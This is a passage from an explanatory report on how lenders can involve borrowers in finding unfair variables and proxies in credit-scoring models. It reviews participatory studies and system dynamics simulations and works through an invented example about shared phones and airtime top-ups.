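| Borrowers | Loan defaults | + |
| Loan defaults | Average credit score | − |
| Average credit score | Loans received | + |

The arrows form two loops. In the first, borrowers' payments raise the group's average score, which brings the group more loans and more borrowers. This loop is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies any change, including a fall. In the second, defaults lower the average score, which reduces lending and leaves fewer people who could default. This loop is balancing, meaning it counteracts change. The term doesn't imply fairness, since the loop limits defaults by shutting people out of credit.

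Someone from Nairobi might add an arrow directly from loans received to payments made, because people sometimes take out one loan to repay another. In the original diagram, a payment is a sign that the borrower is coping, but with the extra arrow it may only mean that another lender approved a loan.

### From arrows to equations

An arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is or how long it takes. To add this, modellers turn the diagram into stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. In the lending model, the number of borrowers, O, is a stock:

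O(t) = O(0) + ∫ (r − p − f) dt, from time 0 to t

Here r is the number of people who receive loans each year, p is the number who finish paying and f is the number who default. The model sets p = O × x / y, where x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers, an 80% chance of repayment and four-year loans, 200 people finish paying each year. If the other 20% default at the same pace, there are 50 defaults each year, and the lender needs 250 new borrowers annually to stay the same size.

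Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending to two groups. Both started with an average credit score of 550, but borrowers in one had an 80% chance of repaying and those in the other 60%. In year 10 the lender either lowered its cutoff or gave people with lower scores longer to repay. The two policies earned almost the same profit. The gap between the groups' scores kept widening with the lower cutoff, but when people had longer to repay, both groups' scores rose and the 60% group gained more, although a gap remained.

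The example shows that a lender looking only at profit would have missed this difference. The details are less convincing. Martin and colleagues blame the lower cutoff for the widening gap, but they also report that scores followed almost the same path when the lender changed nothing. In their model, longer loans slow the rate of default but don't change each group's chance of repaying. A borrower might object that a longer loan leaves more time for someone to fall ill or lose a job.

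Objections like that lead to the last step, revision. The model's boundary is a good place to look for more of them. On the stock and flow diagram, people who default flow into a cloud, which means the model leaves them out from then on. Modellers encourage participants to "challenge the clouds". Someone who has defaulted might say that they then turned to a more expensive lender and fell behind on rent. The group could replace the cloud with a stock of people locked out of ordinary credit and run the simulation again.

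### A gap that grows by itself

Simulation is useful because a lender can't ethically experiment on real people. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean using lending rules that the lender expects to fail. Old loan records can't replace such an experiment because they come from a single lending rule. A test on the day of launch can also mislead. In an example from *FairSense* (2025), a model approves two groups at equal rates at first but later becomes unfair because defaults lower one group's credit scores.

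A feedback loop can widen a gap between groups, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another start above a lender's cutoff. People above it get loans and build a record, while people below it can't. Suppose also that each group's share moves further from 50% every year, by 20% of its current distance. The first group starts 10 points above 50%, so in the first year its share rises two points to 62%, while the second group's falls two points to 38%.

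| Year | Above the cutoff, first and second group | Gap | With savings-group records, first and second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 62% and 38% | 24 points | 66% and 44% | 22 points |
| 2 | 64.4% and 35.6% | 28.8 points | 72.6% and 48.4% | 24.2 points |

The gap in the third column grows by a fifth each year, even though nobody has become less willing to repay. This growth can't continue forever, because the gap would pass 100 points in year 9. A real model would need a balancing loop to slow the growth.

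Now suppose a participant explains that people without loans often pay into a savings group every week, and that nobody reports these payments to lenders. The modeller adds a new flow, assuming that if the lender accepted savings-group records, 10% of the people below the cutoff in each group would rise above it every year. The last two columns show that the second group's share then rises instead of falling, but the gap still widens because the first group benefits too. If only people in the second group belonged to savings groups, the gap would shrink to 18 points and then to 16.

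The participant has therefore changed the forecast and shown the lender that it needs to find out who belongs to savings groups. The simulation can't show that the participant is right, because the 10% is a guess. The lender would have to check it against the records of some real groups.

### Trials outside lending

Both of the 2020 papers use lending as an example, but neither tests the method with borrowers or on real loans. The closest trial, reported in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023), concerned algorithms that help to diagnose disease. The researchers held four monthly video calls, and eight people joined at least one. Two of the researchers, Kuhlberg and Martin, also helped to write the 2020 papers, so the trial isn't independent evidence.

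The organisers began with a graph of the algorithm's accuracy. On the first call, participants replaced it with the share of ill people who get effective treatment. They also wanted the model to include trust in doctors and the memory of deaths that people blamed on poor care. They said from experience that people remember bad events longer than good ones, so in the model a death took twice as long to forget as a successful treatment.

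These additions changed the results. A campaign that increased screening by 15% raised the share of Black Americans who got treatment by only 2%. The algorithm also appeared to work better for Black patients than for white ones, although the organisers had set its true accuracy lower for Black patients. This happened because fewer Black patients with a missed diagnosis came back for a second opinion, so fewer mistakes were found. Lenders have a similar problem, because they rarely learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

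Kuhlberg and colleagues show that a few people can change the question a model addresses, but not that the new model describes health care correctly. The three organisers did the detailed modelling themselves between calls. The participants worked in fields such as education, public health and technology, so they weren't a typical group of patients.

Others have since used the method for different problems. *Increasing school attendance and retention in refugee settings* describes its use in planning a schools programme. *Engaging communities, modeling systems* covers projects on maternal health in Texas that centred on Black women's experiences. The researchers had drawn diagrams but were still turning them into simulations. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* warns that system dynamics can take a lot of time and money and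 produce models too theoretical to act on. There seems to be no published case of a lender using community based system dynamics to design a credit score.

### Workshops, juries and harm scenarios

A lender that wants borrowers' help doesn't have to build a simulation. Other methods are quicker, but they produce different things.

| Method | What participants do | What the lender gets | What it may miss |
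|---|---|---|---|
| Community based system dynamics | Draw and simulate causes | A causal diagram and forecasts based on it | Whether the causes are real |
| Co-design workshop | Develop ideas with the designers | Designs, rules or measures to monitor | Whether the product should exist |
| Citizens' jury | Hear evidence and debate a question | A reasoned recommendation | Problems that few people have |
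| Harm scenarios | Work out how a system could hurt someone | A list of hazards and possible safeguards | How common each harm is |

Researchers have used co-design in lending, but with employees rather than borrowers. Kiva is a US nonprofit that lets individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran three two-hour workshops with nine Kiva employees. The employees helped to identify measures of whether Kiva's system for recommending loans to lenders is fair, including whether it treats people consistently and represents them respectfully. Some of the employees worked closely with Kiva's local partners, but they may not know what borrowers would say. The study also looked at a system that recommends loans, not one that scores credit.

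A citizens' jury is better suited to questions of value, such as whether a lender should look at pharmacy purchases if this would let it approve more people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes the theory behind such juries. Organisers choose people at random to reflect the range of opinion in the population, and the group discusses the trade-offs with experts and reconsiders its views. Random selection makes it harder for a lender to pick people who will agree with it, but it can leave out people who know about a rare problem. If 5% of adults share a phone, a jury of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them.

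Harm scenarios start from a possible harm and work backwards. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps staff in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society organisations and the offices of ombudsmen, who handle complaints from the public. The participants' maps of the system helped the researchers identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't show, such as wrongful refusals that people had no way to contest. No welfare claimants took part. The researchers chose organisations that already act for claimants, partly because people often need legal or technical help to make their case. For a lender, debt advisers could play this role.

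Role-play requires even fewer resources but gives weaker evidence. In *Peeking Inside the Schufa Blackbox* (2023), eight students spent about three hours playing landlords and tenants and writing questions they would want answered about scores from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. This kind of exercise can suggest what to ask real tenants, but students imagining a refusal may overlook how it affects someone with nowhere else to live.

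Software can help with any of these methods. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents a tool that lets a user define two outcomes. The tool builds a model for each and shows how the models differ in accuracy and fairness. It uses data from psychological tests, but a lender could build something similar to let farm workers compare "missed a due date" with "90 days behind".

### Being asked and having a say

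In all of these methods, the lender can listen to borrowers and then do what it had already planned. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorts participation in US anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes into eight rungs by how much power citizens had. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people's support or "cure" them. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear, speak or advise, but officials still decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a share in decisions, from the right to negotiate up to full control of a programme.

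Consultation can still change how officials see a problem. In one of Arnstein's examples, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that these shopkeepers also gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

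Arnstein also shows how a consultation can limit the answers. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted play areas for small children. Most of them didn't know what else they could ask for, and Arnstein thinks they might have ranked play areas lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A lender would make the same mistake if it asked people which of five kinds of phone data they minded least, without telling them that it could make lending decisions using airtime purchases alone.

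Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels of participation: consulting people, including them in discussion of options set by someone else, collaborating with them on new options, and letting them own the process. They reviewed 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 let people influence the user interface. Only eight involved people in order to shape the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its variables or cutoffs. None let participants decide against using AI. Fewer than a quarter reported meeting the same people more than once.

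Limited time and money explain part of this. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing, which may be true if the two hours come early enough to change the plan. The review covers published research, so lenders' own practice could be better or worse.

The overdraft count in the hairdresser's case shows how the four levels differ. A lender that consults customers would ask what they think of the variable. One that includes them would let them debate whether to count overdraft fees or days overdrawn. If the lender collaborated with them, they might propose ignoring overdrafts in the days before a benefit payment. If they owned the process, they could decide that the lender shouldn't read bank accounts at all.

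Few lenders would go that far, because they bear the losses on bad loans. But participants take a risk too. Martin and colleagues warn that a model which precisely describes a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them. If borrowers explain which debts they pay first and why, a lender could use this to design a fairer score or to pressure people who fall behind. Borrowers therefore have good reason to ask for a say in how the lender will use this information before they share it.

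## What do people find when they are asked to examine a credit model?

A lender can also show people a finished model and ask what is wrong with it. Researchers have tried this with members of the public, using loan records that weren't the participants' own. Other researchers have interviewed people who borrow through apps and heard about problems that a loan record wouldn't show.

### Eighteen people write their own tests

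Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, worked with 18 people who had no training in AI, 12 of whom had been approved for a loan before. Each participant spent about 95 minutes with researchers examining a logistic regression that sorted applicants into good and bad credit risks and was right 76% of the time. It was trained on the German Credit data, 1,000 records often used to test fairness methods. The 20 variables include age, sex, savings, job, whether the applicant was a foreign worker and whether they had a registered telephone.

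Participants first said in their own words what a fair model would look like. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness measures, and participants used a prototype to apply them, combine them or build new ones. They could also set rules for the model itself, such as giving a variable no weight. If the prototype didn't support an idea, the researchers coded it on the spot. Participants also decided how much unfairness they would accept, and most chose a limit between 0% and 20%.

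The group produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| One existing measure | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing measures that must all hold | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of the model's results | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for how the model uses its variables | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used one existing measure, only two concerned protected characteristics, one age and the other sex. The other 13 concerned variables such as a person's job. Some of the 13 may have concerned foreign worker status, which Luo and colleagues class as sensitive rather than protected.

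An IT manager who had never taken out a loan wanted to protect unskilled workers, and chose this criterion:

P(predicted good | actually good, unskilled) = P(predicted good | actually good, other job)

The vertical bar means "among". Among people who were good risks, the model should correctly classify the same share of unskilled workers as of everyone else. Suppose it correctly classifies 60 of 80 good risks who are unskilled (75%) and 540 of 600 who have other jobs (90%). The gap is 15 points, so the model fails if the participant accepts a gap of at most 10. A lender could easily run this test on its own records, but it might never think to, because the law doesn't protect unskilled workers. The test also leaves out refused applicants, since nobody knows which of them would have been good risks.

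Other participants defined familiar groups differently. One wanted to protect people under 25 and people over 65, but researchers who use these data usually protect only the young. Some wanted to protect applicants with more than two dependants.

These ideas came mostly from general knowledge. Thirteen participants imagined biases that other people might face, and only five drew on their own disadvantages. One of the five blamed an earlier refusal on being an immigrant. This matters because the usual argument for participation is that people know things from experience that designers don't.

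Rules about variables are the largest set of criteria but the least useful for finding proxies. Ten of the 18 banned certain variables from the model. One participant, who worked in law, banned sex, foreign worker status and the telephone. A model without those three variables would meet this criterion no matter how few women or foreign workers it approved, and other variables could still carry the same information.

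A 19-year-old with some experience of loans wanted sex and age to have no weight and credit history to outweigh everything else. That could shut out borrowers with little credit history, although it sounds reasonable. Someone who had been refused a loan for lack of a credit history might have objected.

### Why so many people objected to the telephone

The telephone had already come up in *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same data. Thirty people without AI training chose which variables to check for unfairness, picked a measure for each one and set a limit, which took nearly two hours on average. Four participants thought a fair model should simply judge whether people can afford a loan. The researchers left these four participants' answers out of the main analysis because the available measures didn't fit that view.

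The other 26 chose about six variables each, and together they chose every variable except the size of the loan. The most common choices were sex and foreign worker status, with 21 participants each, and age, with 20. Protected characteristics were therefore still central, which is a reason not to give too much weight to the two out of 15 in the later study. But 15 participants chose the telephone, 12 the number of dependants and 10 the purpose of the loan.

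Eight people ranked the telephone variable among their top three concerns. One said, "the whole telephone thing, I think that's just nonsense". Participants who objected to such variables mostly thought them irrelevant to the decision. Their objection is about relevance, which is similar to the "nexus" that US regulators look for, and isn't evidence that the variable reveals anyone's sex or origin.

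Participants chose counterfactual fairness more often than any other measure. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, a tester changes one value in a person's record, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the prediction changes. Participants also chose this measure most often for the telephone.

This measure is easy to understand but bad at finding proxies. Suppose a lender has deleted sex from its model, which now relies on a type of phone that mostly women own. Changing an applicant's recorded sex can't affect the prediction, so the model passes. Changing the type of phone would show that the model uses it, but not that the phone stands in for sex.

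On this measure, the largest gap participants would accept averaged 6% for age and 4.75% for the telephone, whereas a common US benchmark allows 20%. Ten of the 26 participants reordered their priorities during the session. A lender that sent out a quick survey might therefore get different answers from one that gave people time to explore the model.

### Can the public repair a model?

The 2025 and 2026 studies grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) examined what loan officers and data scientists at a bank in Italy needed to investigate a model's fairness. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) studied people with no special knowledge of lending or AI.

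Nakao and colleagues held workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans. One British participant came close to describing a proxy when objecting to the assumption that "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community". The researchers used the workshops to design a screen on which people could inspect individual decisions and change the weight of each variable.

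The researchers then gave 388 people 20 minutes each to examine a model with a known fault. It approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, compared with 0.854 times in the bank's original decisions. On average, 24% of participants' verdicts on foreigners' applications were "unfair", compared with 16% for citizens' applications. But many participants said afterwards that they hadn't found any systematic errors.

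The 230 participants who changed some of the model's weights to correct it had mixed results. When Nakao and colleagues averaged all the changes, the adverse impact ratio rose to 0.814. But when they applied each person's changes separately, half the participants raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and half lowered it, to an average of 0.63. A lender that consulted only one of these people would have been as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it.

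The people who narrowed the gap differed most clearly from those who widened it in how they treated variables such as the type of loan and the bank's own rating of the applicant's risk. Both groups treated nationality fairly similarly. Some of the gap may therefore have come from variables that act as proxies for nationality, though there is no sign that participants knew this. A model can also raise the ratio by refusing more citizens, which wouldn't help any foreigner.

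The results also depend on who takes part. Nakao and colleagues grouped participants by scores for their country's culture, and the ratio after the participants' changes ranged from 0.792 to 0.888 across the groups. The reasons for the differences are uncertain, because national scores are a crude guide to individuals and almost 90% of participants came from Europe.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tested a more complex model on Home Credit, a public set of loan records. When a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers retrained the model as if the opposite outcome had been correct. The 58 people in the first experiment couldn't see the effects of their feedback, while the 66 in the second watched the gaps between groups change as they worked.

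The table shows what happened when Taka and colleagues pooled all the decisions participants had marked as unfair. The adverse impact ratio here is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest.

| Measure | First experiment, before and after | Second experiment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio by sex | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Ratio by marital status | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
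| Ratio by age | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.63 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% to 65.0% | 69.9% to 69.2% |

Participants widened two of the gaps even though they could see them. The experiments used different training data, so they can't show that the extra information did harm. Many participants may not have been trying to equalise approval rates. Before the second experiment, 31 of the 66 said that fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 said it meant not disproportionately disadvantaging protected groups. In the first experiment, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other variable.

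More seriously, the method treats an opinion as if it were a repayment record. A participant may think it unfair to refuse a loan to a single mother with a low income, but she may still be unable to repay it. A model trained on that opinion may then learn from a new kind of false label, one that favours the borrower.

### What borrowers in India told interviewers

For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 people with low or middle incomes, mostly from two states in southern India, who had used instant-loan apps. The interviewees described behaviour that could badly distort the results of a credit model, though they weren't asked to inspect one.

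The apps are designed for one person with one phone. Relatives and friends often helped people install them, apply for loans and manage payments, and some people borrowed through someone else's phone and profile. One woman used her husband's because she suspected that men got bigger loans as a result of their higher pay and credit cards. She advised a friend to do the same.

A lender would record that loan as a man's, and if she repaid on time, the repayment would count toward her husband's credit history. A test that compared women with men would count her as a man. People may share a phone deliberately because of what they believe about the model, and not only because they have too few phones. If enough women did this, the lender's records would understate both how many women want loans and how many repay them.

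Repayments can also mislead lenders. Some apps raised people's limits as they repaid, which one participant compared to clearing a level in a game. This person had borrowed from friends to repay one app, then from another app to repay the friends, and at one point had loans from four apps. Each lender could have mistaken this person for a good customer. Moonshot's employee suspected something similar in Nairobi, but this account comes directly from a borrower.

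Ramesh and colleagues also found that several borrowers felt uneasy about giving an app access to their contacts, location or messages, but agreed anyway. One compared sharing this data to pledging gold for a gold loan. Others felt that withholding data would suggest they meant to cheat. These borrowers agreed because they needed money, so their consent is little evidence that they thought the data were a fair basis for a decision.

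Complaints are an equally poor guide to errors. When the app refused a woman who was sure she deserved a loan, she assumed she had made a typing mistake. Other applicants were ashamed and told nobody. A lender that relied on such people to report errors would conclude that its model worked well.

These borrowers worried more about leaked data and gossip than about discrimination, and they weren't looking for proxies. Their worry was reasonable, since some lenders had harassed borrowers' contacts, and one participant lost friends and a job as a result. Several participants were grateful to the loan companies and took part in the study to say so.

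One participant, who had dark skin, praised an app because it "does not see caste or religion or skin color", but also talked about lightening a photo of their face to get past the app's checks. A borrower cannot test either belief from their own approval or refusal, because detecting a proxy requires comparing many people.

### Kenya and Britain

The evidence from borrowers in Kenya is less direct. Moonshot seems to have learned something useful about people with several loans from its surveys and focus groups, but the published account doesn't show whether borrowers identified any variable that was unfair to a group.

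A British project used applicants' own answers instead of the lender's data. *Rethinking Credit* (Pena, 2025) describes work with the Centre for Responsible Credit, a charity that focuses on lower-income households. The charity's FlexMyRent scheme let social housing tenants pay less rent in difficult months and more in easier ones. Applicants proposed a payment plan and answered questions about their finances, such as how often they had money left after paying for essentials. Housing officers then decided whom to admit, without using credit bureau data.

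Pena planned to test whether the answers predicted missed payments and then to interview tenants, but the account predates the findings. The idea is attractive because a tenant can explain a bad month that a bank statement would only record. But applicants for an ordinary loan might have more reason to exaggerate, and better answers wouldn't show which variables in an existing model are proxies.

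### How strong is the evidence that people can find proxies?

To show that the telephone was a proxy, someone would have to check whether having one was linked to being in a protected group, and whether it still predicted repayment among people in the same group. The participants in Luo and colleagues' 2026 study weren't asked to check either, so their objections could be a good reason to run those checks but can't replace them.

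People can also overlook data that stand in for a protected characteristic because the data seem relevant to credit. For example, many would probably not flag a count of overdraft fees, which looks closely related to repayment.

The German data make it hard to say how people would judge a modern lender's model, because they were published in 1994 and contain no bank transactions or device records. A registered telephone probably meant a landline, so people's views on that variable tell us little about how they would judge the use of a SIM card's age. Participants also found the work mentally demanding with only 20 variables to consider, while Zhao and Cochran's bank data alone had 1,976.

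Some of the groups that participants defined had no members in the data, so the prototype added artificial records for them. Participants could then see a result straight away, but a result based on artificial records can't show how the model treated real applicants.

The samples are also small and unrepresentative. Luo and colleagues recruited their 18 participants through public notices and a university's social media, and 11 of them had a master's degree. The online experiments were larger but gave people only about 20 minutes. Nakao, who works for the technology company Fujitsu, and Stumpf, of the University of Glasgow, co-wrote all four studies in which lay people assessed a model, so the results are not independent of each other. Fujitsu helped to fund the two most recent studies.

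No published study seems to have compared the failures that a team finds with and without participation. Nakao and colleagues came closest, because they knew in advance what was wrong with their model. But the flaw was a gap in approval rates between nationalities, which an analyst with the nationality column could have found in a minute by dividing one rate by the other.

A better trial would give two teams the same model and the same amount of time. Both would run the usual tests, and one would also consult borrowers. The researchers would count the real faults and false alarms each team reported. The model would need some faults that can't be seen in its columns, such as loans to women under their husbands' names, because that is where borrowers are most likely to know something the analysts don't. The evidence for such knowledge comes mainly from interviews, and nobody has measured how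 many lending decisions it would change.

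## How would a lender turn borrowers' knowledge into checks on its data?

When a borrower says she shares her phone, the lender learns something useful, but not whether its model misjudges her. To find out, it has to test her account against repayment records. Before launching a model, the lender could choose who takes part, explain each variable to them, collect accounts of when the variable would mislead, write each account as a prediction, test it, decide what to change and report back. No lender seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure, although several have tried parts of it.

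This section uses an invented example. A lender makes $450 loans through a phone app. It earns $50 on each loan that is repaid and loses the full $450 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. It refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. Its new model treats irregular airtime top-ups as a sign of unsteady income.

### Who should take part?

The lender needs to hear from people who see many borrowers' finances, as well as from borrowers and the people missing from its records. Loan officers hear applicants explain their circumstances. Debt advisers learn which bills people pay first when money runs out, though they rarely meet borrowers who repaid easily. Community lenders, which serve people banks tend to neglect, may know an applicant for years before making a loan.

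Some evidence suggests that loan officers know things a credit file leaves out. In *Beyond Conventional Models*, Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues (2022) studied nonprofit lenders that mainly serve Native American communities. At one, Four Bands Community Fund in South Dakota, loan officers gave each business applicant a "character score" before lending, based on factors such as reputation, support networks and financial knowledge.

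Among 100 of these loans, each extra point of character score was associated with a 13-percentage-point lower chance of ever paying late, after adjustment for credit score, income and other traits. The credit score was no longer statistically significant once the character score was included, and Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues conclude that the character score was the better predictor. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimated benefit of 100 extra points of credit score fell from 18 percentage points to 11, which is still large, and 100 loans may be too few to measure it reliably. The sample also deliberately included extra late payers and left out everyone the lender had refused.

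Loan officers who rely on what they know about applicants can also favour people they like. Neel's *Redefining 'Character'* contrasts two applicants. One has banked at the same place for years without an overdraft, but she has a thin credit file and no loan officer knows her, so the bank refuses her. The other owns a restaurant, often brings the bank's staff lunch, and has a loan officer arguing for her. Neel advises lenders to check in their own records which signals predict repayment. In the procedure described here, loan officers should therefore give reasons the lender can test, such as "market traders run out of cash before a delivery", rather than verdicts on individuals.

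### Explaining a variable in plain words

How a lender explains a decision affects which mistakes people notice. In *Credit where credit is due*, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, tested whether people could spot wrong data about the applicant and faulty logic in the algorithm behind a credit decision. Listing the data used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian trade body AFIA.

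A workshop about variables is mainly a search for faulty logic, so a list is a reasonable start. Because the participants judged decisions rather than variables, the lender should still test its explanations on a few people first. For airtime top-ups, it could say: "We look at how many days pass between your airtime purchases. If the gaps vary a lot, we think you are more likely to miss a payment." It could then show two made-up customers, one who buys $5 of airtime every Friday and one who buys $1 at a time whenever she has cash.

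The lender should next ask about other people as well: "Who do you know who tops up like this but pays what they owe?" Borrowers who are ashamed of a refusal may find it easier to talk about a neighbour.

### From an account to a prediction

Suppose several participants say that women often share a phone with their families, as interviews with real borrowers also suggest. Whoever has cash buys the airtime, so irregular top-ups are a poor measure of any one woman's income.

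The lender writes this down as a failure mode, a specific way a system can go wrong for identifiable people and for an identifiable reason. It also predicts that irregular top-ups will go with a much higher default rate among men, but not among women. Before checking the records, it writes down what result would count against this explanation, because otherwise it could find a story to fit whatever the records showed. If irregular top-ups went with double the default rate for both sexes, phone sharing would be too rare to matter or wouldn't have the effect participants described.

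Other accounts need different data:

| Account | Prediction | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rent leaves the account two days before benefits arrive | People whose overdrafts always end with a benefit payment default less often than others with as many overdrafts | Transaction dates, which it may already hold |
| Self-employed people correct their income several times on the form | Among the self-employed, corrections don't predict default | Typing records and type of work |
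| A woman changes her number to escape a violent partner | A new SIM says little about her ability to repay | Too few cases for a statistical test |

The last account is too important to ignore just because the lender can't count the cases. The lender could let any applicant with a new number offer other evidence, without asking why the number changed.

### Testing the shared handset

The lender has records of 800 past borrowers, whom it approved before it used top-ups.

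| Past borrowers | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, regular top-ups | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Women, irregular top-ups | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Men, regular top-ups | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Men, irregular top-ups | 100 | 16 | 16% |

As predicted, irregular top-ups more than double the default rate among men and barely change it among women. A model without a column for sex would combine the two groups and predict a 12% risk for all 200 people with irregular top-ups. The lender would then refuse them all, even though the women as a group meet its 10% standard.

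The lender shouldn't rely on these numbers alone. If women and men with irregular top-ups really defaulted at the same rate, a gap of eight points or more would still appear in about one sample in ten. With four times as many borrowers and the same percentages, the chance of a gap that large would be below one in a thousand.

The lender may also be unable to record sex or use it in a score, as with most US loans. But the participants attributed irregular top-ups to phone sharing, which the lender can ask about directly. Suppose it asks the 200 past borrowers with irregular top-ups whether anyone else uses their phone.

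| Irregular top-ups | Share a handset | Use it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 75 people, 3 defaults | 25 people, 5 defaults |
| Men | 25 people, 1 default | 75 people, 15 defaults |
| Default rate, both sexes | 4% | 20% |

Among people who share, women and men default at the same rate, and the same is true of people who don't. Sex predicted default only because it stood in for sharing. The new question therefore replaces the missing column, and it also identifies 25 men whom the model misjudges and 25 women for whom irregular top-ups do signal a high risk.

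People who defaulted might not answer the lender's messages, which would distort the result. Asking new applicants would avoid this, but the lender would have to wait to see whether they repaid their loans.

### Drop the variable, replace it or run a trial

The lender now has several options for applicants like these 200.

| Response | People who get a loan | Defaults | Lender's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
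| Keep the variable | None | 0 | $0 |
| Drop it | All 200 | 24 | −$2,000 |
| Ignore irregular top-ups for people who share | 75 women and 25 men | 4 | +$3,000 |
| Approve 100 at random as a trial | About 50 women and 50 men | About 12 | About −$1,000 |

Dropping the variable is the simplest option. The model would then predict a risk of about 8% for all 800 borrowers, and the lender would approve everyone. That would help the women, but the lender would also approve 100 men with a 16% risk, and some of them would end up with debts they can't pay.

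Replacing it with a measure that accounts for sharing works best here, if people answer honestly. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, a US lender should be able to show that it added the question to improve its predictions, not to favour women.

A trial makes most sense when the lender has always refused people with irregular top-ups and so has no record of how they repay. If 50 of the 100 people in the trial shared a phone, the lender would expect two defaults among those 50 and ten among the other 50. A gap that big would arise by chance in about one trial in fifty. Monedo's random loans in Spain mostly failed, but a trial limited to people just above the cutoff costs much less. The lender could protect borrowers in the trial by waiving late fees and not reporting their missed payments to a credit bureau.

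A test at Kiva, the US nonprofit, shows why a lender should test participants' accounts before acting on them. Kiva's *Expanding access to capital in the U.S. through data-driven partnership* (2023) describes its interest-free loans to US small businesses. Before appealing to the public, applicants had 15 days to persuade 5 to 50 people they knew to contribute. Those who failed described obstacles including small networks, poor internet connections and a fear of losing clients by asking them for money.

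Kiva and a research lab, Learning Collider, then chose some applicants at random to skip this stage and gave others a lower target, for example two backers instead of 15. Overall repayment was 13 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, though the results are preliminary and cover few applicants. The obstacles may still be real, since a rule can predict repayment and still shut out reliable people. Backers may help a lender identify reliable borrowers, or borrowers may try harder to repay because they don't want to let friends down. A narrower change, such as more time for people without broadband, might have worked better, but Kiva doesn't report testing one.

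Whatever the lender decides, it should tell participants which of their claims the records supported, which the records contradicted and which it couldn't test. Participants may be able to explain a surprising result. In the handset example, they might point out that some people who "use a phone alone" borrow someone else's at weekends, and the lender could then reword its question.

### How community lenders have rebuilt underwriting

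Some lenders go further and let the people they serve write the criteria. They usually want to change the "five Cs" of credit: capacity to repay, the owner's capital, collateral, business conditions and character. In *Relationship-Based Lending*, Nakhasi and Glasgo argue that several of these penalise people for past discrimination. For example, families who couldn't build wealth because of it have less capital and collateral. Both worked for Community Credit Lab, a nonprofit that designed loan funds with local organisations.

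One of its partners, Native Women Lead, supports businesses owned by Native American women. Applicants to its Matriarch Restorative Fund answer five questions, including whether the business is rooted in Indigenous values and whether it solves a problem. Staff and other entrepreneurs in the network assess the answers. They also apply financial criteria, checking that the owner has a clear use for the money and can fit the repayments into her budget.

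By July 2022 the fund had lent $270,000, or only seven loans at the average size. Borrowers had five years to repay and an average of six months before the first payment, so it was too early to judge the results. Nakhasi and Glasgo report 99% repayment at Native Women Lead's earlier funds, but the terms of those loans may have been unusually generous. *Moving Beyond the 5 Cs of Lending*, by Roanhorse and Gloshay, describes an earlier programme in which Native Women Lead charged no interest and forgave half of each loan once the borrower had repaid the other half. A high repayment rate on such loans is weak evidence of how the same people would manage an ordinary one.

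That programme was part of Co-op Capital, in which a New Mexico credit union let community organisations choose borrowers. It lent about $1 million to more than 200 people. Roanhorse and Gloshay, who co-founded Native Women Lead, write that its default rate was lower than at most microlenders, but they don't give the figure.

Community Credit Lab also worked on a pilot funded by Common Future, a nonprofit that later acquired the lab. Local partners set the criteria and loan terms and chose the borrowers. They kept some conventional requirements. For example, ConnectUP! in Minnesota wanted 24 months of consistent revenue, according to YES! Magazine's *Lending on Character, Not Credit Scores*. Common Future's staff called the pilot a tremendous success in ImpactAlpha's *Lending on character, not collateral, to shift capital and power*, which reports nearly $900,000 in loans to 18 businesses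 but not how many borrowers were repaying.

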